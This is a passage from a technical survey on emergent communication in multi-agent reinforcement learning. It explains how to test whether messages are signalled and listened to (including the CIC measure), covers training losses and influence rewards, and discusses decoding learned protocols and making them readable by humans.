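4. Measure whether changing a message changes the receiver's behaviour. This is positive listening.

The last two terms come from *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019). The paper recommends retraining because silencing a trained team can give misleading results. Neural networks may fail on inputs they have never received, even if the missing messages contained nothing useful.

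A variant of the number game shows how. Suppose the receiver can see $s$ for itself, the sender always transmits 1, and the receiver has learned to answer $a = s \cdot m$. The message contains no information, but silencing the channel changes the answer to 0 and the reward from 0 to $-1$. Exactly the same drop occurs in the original game with $w = v = 1$, where the message contains everything the receiver needs. Messages from other episodes tell the two teams apart:

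| Team | Own messages | Silence | Messages from other episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working protocol | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Constant message | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The working team does worse with shuffled messages than in silence, because half of them are wrong and the receiver acts on them.

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, turn this comparison into a sum. With $U$ for the average score,

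$$U_{\text{own}} - U_{\text{none}} = (U_{\text{other}} - U_{\text{none}}) + (U_{\text{own}} - U_{\text{other}}).$$

The first bracket is the effect of receiving any message of the usual kind, and the second is the effect of its content. The total gain is 1 in both cases, but it splits into $-1 + 2$ for the working protocol and $1 + 0$ for the constant message.

They applied the test to pairs of language models that exchange internal vectors instead of text. On arithmetic word problems, messages lowered the accuracy of a model with four billion parameters by only 1.00 percentage point. But that figure combined a loss of 6.17 points from receiving a message at all with a gain of 5.17 points from its content. On competition mathematics, messages raised the same model's accuracy by 15 points, while messages about a different problem raised it by 8.33 points. The mathematics test had only 60 problems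 and one run, so this breakdown of the gain is rough.

Zhang and Emu also replaced the sender's message with one that the receiver generated for itself, using the same amount of computation. On the arithmetic problems, the smaller model did no worse with its own message. Both models could read the whole problem, so a second agent had little to add. In the speaker-listener task, by contrast, the listener could not work out the target's colour by itself, however much computation it used.

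### Measuring signalling and listening

Both measures use mutual information, which is the number of bits by which one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(M; X) = \sum_{m,x} p(m,x)\, \log_2 \frac{p(m,x)}{p(m)\,p(x)}.$$

The mutual information between a message and a variable $X$ is zero if the two are unrelated. For signalling, $X$ is the sender's observation or its next action, and the measure is called speaker consistency when $X$ is the next action. For listening, $X$ is the receiver's action, but the calculation must account for the receiver's situation.

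The two-agent game with cancelling rewards shows why. Agent 1 sends its digit $s_1$, and agent 2 should choose the action that makes $s_1 + s_2 + a_2$ even. The table compares a receiver that does this with one that copies its own digit. Its four rows are equally likely.

| $s_1$ | Message | $s_2$ | Action if it listens | Action if it copies $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
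| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Signalling is one bit in both cases because the message always equals $s_1$. Over all four rows, each action is equally common after either message, so the mutual information between message and action, known as instantaneous coordination, is zero for both receivers. It therefore does not detect that one of them is listening. With $s_2$ fixed at 0, the listening receiver changes its action whenever the message changes, so the mutual information is one bit for that receiver and still zero for the other.

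Lowe and colleagues call this second kind of measure the causal influence of communication, or CIC. It holds the receiver's situation fixed, changes the message, and averages the resulting mutual information over many situations. A receiver that followed the message in only 80% of rounds would score 0.28 bits. One that always chose the wrong action would score a full bit while receiving a reward of $-1$ every round, so a high CIC doesn't show that the messages are useful.

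Their algorithm weights each message by the sender's probability of sending it, given the sender's current observation. For a deterministic sender, such as MADDPG's without exploration noise, only one message has any weight, so the result is zero even if the receiver's action depends entirely on the message. The table's calculation avoids this by using both messages that the sender transmits across its different digits.

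CIC in this form also covers only the receiver's next action. Eccles and colleagues extended it to all the messages received so far:

$$\text{CIC}(x_t) = H(a_t \mid x_t') - H(a_t \mid x_t),$$

where $H$ is entropy, $x_t$ is the receiver's history and $x_t'$ is the same history without its messages. To estimate the first term, they run the receiver's network with zeros in place of messages and train that version to predict what the receiver does on average.

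### Informative messages that receivers ignore

Lowe and colleagues found a case where signalling was strong but listening was almost absent. Two agents played a game in which a payoff table set each agent's reward for every pair of actions. The table was filled with new random numbers each round, and both agents could see all of it. Each agent sent one symbol in turn, and then both acted at the same time. The agents had separate rewards, so their interests only partly agreed, and they learned with REINFORCE, without a centralised critic.

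An agent's message turned out to be a good guide to its own next action. The researchers then repeated the training with random symbols delivered in place of the real ones. Nobody could benefit from a message in these runs, but speaker consistency was just as high:

| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Random symbols delivered | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
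| Message output never trained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate network for messages | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Rewards barely changed either. With two actions, for example, agents averaged 1.43 normally and 1.42 with random symbols. CIC was also close to its minimum, which, as published, is the natural logarithm of the number of symbols instead of zero. With two actions, CIC averaged 1.408 against a minimum of 1.386. It was within 2% of the minimum in 89.3% of games with two actions and 99.9% of games with eight.

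The last two rows of the table show that the false signal arose because the agent computed its action and its message from the same hidden layer. To choose actions well, the network had to separate situations that called for different actions, so any message computed from that layer would tend to differ between them too, even with random output weights. A separate message network removed most of the effect, though some remained with four actions.

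The agents had little reason to use each other's messages because both saw all the payoffs, and a network trained to predict the opponent's action did about as well without the opponent's message as with it. The experiment therefore doesn't indicate how often receivers ignore messages in tasks where the sender has private information, but it does show that signalling alone is poor evidence of communication. Signalling could mislead in the same way in DIAL and TarMAC, whose agents also compute messages and actions from a common hidden state. None of the efficiency measures in *Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tests whether a receiver responds to messages.

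### Training agents to signal and to listen

If a team fails these tests, one remedy is to put the measures into the training loss. Eccles and colleagues did this with two additions to RIAL-style agents. The sender's loss is

$$L_{\text{signal}} = -\lambda\, H(\bar{\pi}_M) + \mathbb{E}\big[(H(m \mid x) - H_{\text{target}})^2\big].$$

The first term favours using all the symbols equally often overall. The second keeps the message's randomness in any one situation close to a target, typically half the maximum. Minimising that randomness instead would maximise mutual information, but it led to poor solutions. The researchers suspect this is because gradients become infinite near deterministic policies and a sender can't move gradually from one nearly deterministic code to another.

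The receiver's loss rewards it for acting differently from how it would act without messages:

$$L_{\text{listen}} = -\sum_a \big|\pi(a \mid x) - \bar{\pi}(a \mid x')\big|.$$

In the number game, a similar loss would push $v$ away from zero in one direction or the other as long as the messages varied, which would be enough to give the sender a gradient.

They tested both losses with 50 runs per setting. In the first task, a speaker sees a handwritten digit, and a listener with its own digit has to name the sum of the two digits. In the second, Treasure Hunt, one agent can find treasure in a set of tunnels but can't reach it, while the other can reach it but has to search for it. A run counts as useful if the agents do clearly better than agents without communication.

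| Added loss | Digit sum, useful runs | Treasure Hunt, useful runs | Treasure Hunt, average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| Listening | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
| Both | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

The researchers also tracked how much each agent could have gained from the channel during training on the digit task. The speaker's potential gain rose before the listener's with the listening loss, and after it with the signalling loss. Training one agent with its loss thus gives the other something to learn from, which is missing when both agents have to discover communication together.

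Neither the signalling loss nor the listening loss favours useful messages over useless ones. A sender with a narrow channel can satisfy the signalling loss by reporting irrelevant facts. The listening loss encourages the receiver to react to messages, but most ways of reacting do harm. In Treasure Hunt, many teams settled on a protocol in which the finder reported on only one tunnel. Training with these losses also weakens signalling and listening as tests of communication, because a team will show both whether or not its messages help. Testing whether the messages help therefore requires comparing the team's rewards with and without the right messages.

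*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar benefit from directly training agents to listen. Its agents are language models that discuss and vote on which of them is the impostor. Adding a listening loss to reinforcement learning greatly raised success rates, and a reward for helpful messages raised them further. The listening loss also improved the agents' messages, even without that reward.

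### Rewards for influence

Jaques and colleagues reward the sender instead of changing the receiver's loss. Besides its reward from the environment, agent $k$ earns

$$c^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(a^j \mid m^k, s^j)\,\|\,p(a^j \mid s^j)\big),$$

where $s^j$ is what receiver $j$ observes. The second distribution averages over the messages that $k$ could have sent, so the sender earns more when its actual message changes the receiver's behaviour more. Calculating this requires access to the receiver's policy during training.

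In Cleanup and in Harvest, another apple-gathering game, agents with the influence reward learned faster and collected more for most of training. In Cleanup, the best setting trained the messages on influence alone. Influence rose above its average in fewer than 10% of time steps.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that senders are rewarded for affecting others' actions whether or not anyone benefits. Jaques and colleagues argue that receivers will respond only to helpful messages, because they train only on the environment's reward and are free to ignore what they are sent. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents that were more open to influence also tended to receive more reward, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This fits their argument, but settings that help agents learn well in general could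 produce the same correlations.

An influence reward also failed to help on the two tasks Eccles and colleagues tried, producing no useful runs out of 50 on the digit task and no significant improvement in Treasure Hunt. They point out that the most influential message for a given receiver need not depend on what the sender sees, so a sender could earn the reward by always transmitting the symbol that causes the largest reaction. The reward also gives little guidance at the start of training, when receivers hardly react to any message.

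A more recent result supports training for influence. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models* (2025) trains one agent to send information to another, using a loss that favours messages that change the receiver's policy. Without that loss, agents needed almost twice as many interactions to reach the same performance, and their final performance was worse in the more random environments. The sender also has a learned model of the environment, so its messages may already contain useful information when the influence loss begins to affect them.

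### Decoding a protocol

Once the tests show that a team uses its messages, the next task is to find out what they mean. Foerster and colleagues decoded DIAL's solution to the switch riddle with three prisoners by sampling 1,000 episodes and summarising the behaviour as a decision tree. From the third day on, a prisoner who enters the room needs to know whether one or two different prisoners have been there before. If all three had been, the third would already have announced it. One position of the switch stands for one earlier visitor and the other for two, which leads to these rules:

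| Switch position means | First visit | Repeat visit |
|---|---|---|
| One earlier visitor | Set the switch to "two" | Leave it |
| Two earlier visitors | Announce that everyone has been | Leave it |

The messages in the multi-step digit game were just as easy to interpret. The researchers again sampled 1,000 episodes and plotted the bit that an agent sent at each step for each digit it saw. The agents had learned a binary code that identifies each digit by a sequence of four bits.

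Both codes are readable because the sender has only a few facts to report and each symbol has a fixed meaning. With four prisoners, the number of earlier visitors can be one, two or three, but the switch still has only two positions, so its meaning must depend on the day or on what the visitor remembers. The number of histories to examine also grows quickly. Each day a prisoner can observe one of three things (being outside the room, or inside with the switch on or off), which gives 729 possible histories over six days and 59,049 over ten.

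Treasure Hunt is only slightly larger, but its codes are already harder to read. Eccles and colleagues recorded where the treasure was whenever the finder sent each of its five symbols. In a run with the median reward, the treasure was in the rightmost of the four tunnels 75% of the time when the finder sent one symbol. Another symbol was almost meaningless, since each tunnel held the treasure between 20% and 28% of the time. In the run with the highest reward, no symbol identified a tunnel with more than 56% reliability, and two symbols had nearly the same meaning. Individual symbols were therefore less clear in the better protocol. Part of its meaning may lie in sequences of symbols, which this analysis can't capture.

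Such a table also shows only what the sender's symbols correlate with, so the researchers tested how the collector responded to them. After 100 frames, they replaced every later message with the symbol that most strongly indicated a certain tunnel. In the median run, the collector reached that tunnel after 36.1 steps on average, compared with 100.6 when it received the finder's real messages. In the best run, the figures were 41.3 and 85.4.

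Continuous messages are also harder to interpret because they don't come from a fixed list of symbols. A message's form may reflect how often something occurred in training, as with DDCL's shorter messages for common goals.

### Messages that people can read

*Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* (2022) argues that codes learned without human data are unlikely to suit people, because the codes are often continuous while people use discrete words. It therefore limits messages to a set of learned prototypes. This makes a code easier to list, but someone still has to work out what each prototype means. Discrete messages can also express relations. In *Speaking Your Language* (Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues, 2024), agents learned to describe where parts of an observation were relative to each other, with over 90% accuracy.

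Other methods connect the messages to an existing language from the start. Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, first let large language models play the task through a text interface and collect the messages they write. The reinforcement-learning agents then train on the task reward plus a loss that measures the angle between their message vector and the vector for the language model's sentence in the same situation:

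$$L = \sum \big[1 - \cos(c, c_h)\big],$$

where $c$ is the agent's message and $c_h$ the vector for the sentence. To translate a message, the system finds the sentence whose vector is closest. The researchers report that this kept task performance, sped up learning and let agents work with teammates they hadn't trained with. However, the search for the closest sentence always returns something, even if the message means something that no stored sentence expresses. Situations missing from the language models' data also provide no guidance.

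*Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-way conflict between task performance, short messages and readability. Its method compresses messages into discrete symbols and uses data from a language model to align the symbols with human concepts.

Toquebiau and colleagues trained agents to communicate in words. A set of rules turns each observation into a short description, such as the compass direction of a visible prey, and the agents learn to produce and understand these descriptions while they learn the task. A centralised value function, which receives all the observations and messages, guides the training. Across five tasks, these agents ended up performing better than three kinds of agents that developed their own codes, and about as well as agents whose messages came directly from the rules. Their messages averaged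 only 1.19 words.

This comparison doesn't show that human language is a better code than a learned one. The rules describe only what matters for the task, so the designers had already chosen what to send, and the agents received a correct message for every observation. The other agents had to learn both from the reward, in two cases with help from an additional loss. Agents that sent raw observations did worse than those that used the language, which suggests that this selection itself helped.

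A common language did help agents work with partners they hadn't trained with. When Toquebiau and colleagues mixed agents from separate training runs, teams that used the common language had the highest success rate in every combination, and their performance fell only moderately. Performance fell more for teams that developed their own codes, including those trained with a loss similar to the one Li and colleagues use. That version of Li and colleagues' method sent only four numbers per message, so it may not represent the original well.

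The researchers also inserted messages by hand to see whether a person could direct the agents. Agents moved north more often after a message that a prey was to the north than after no message. The effect was less clear for "west", because these agents already tended to go west when they received no message. The test used an empty environment and messages chosen by the researchers, so it does not show how well the agents would work with a person during a real hunt.
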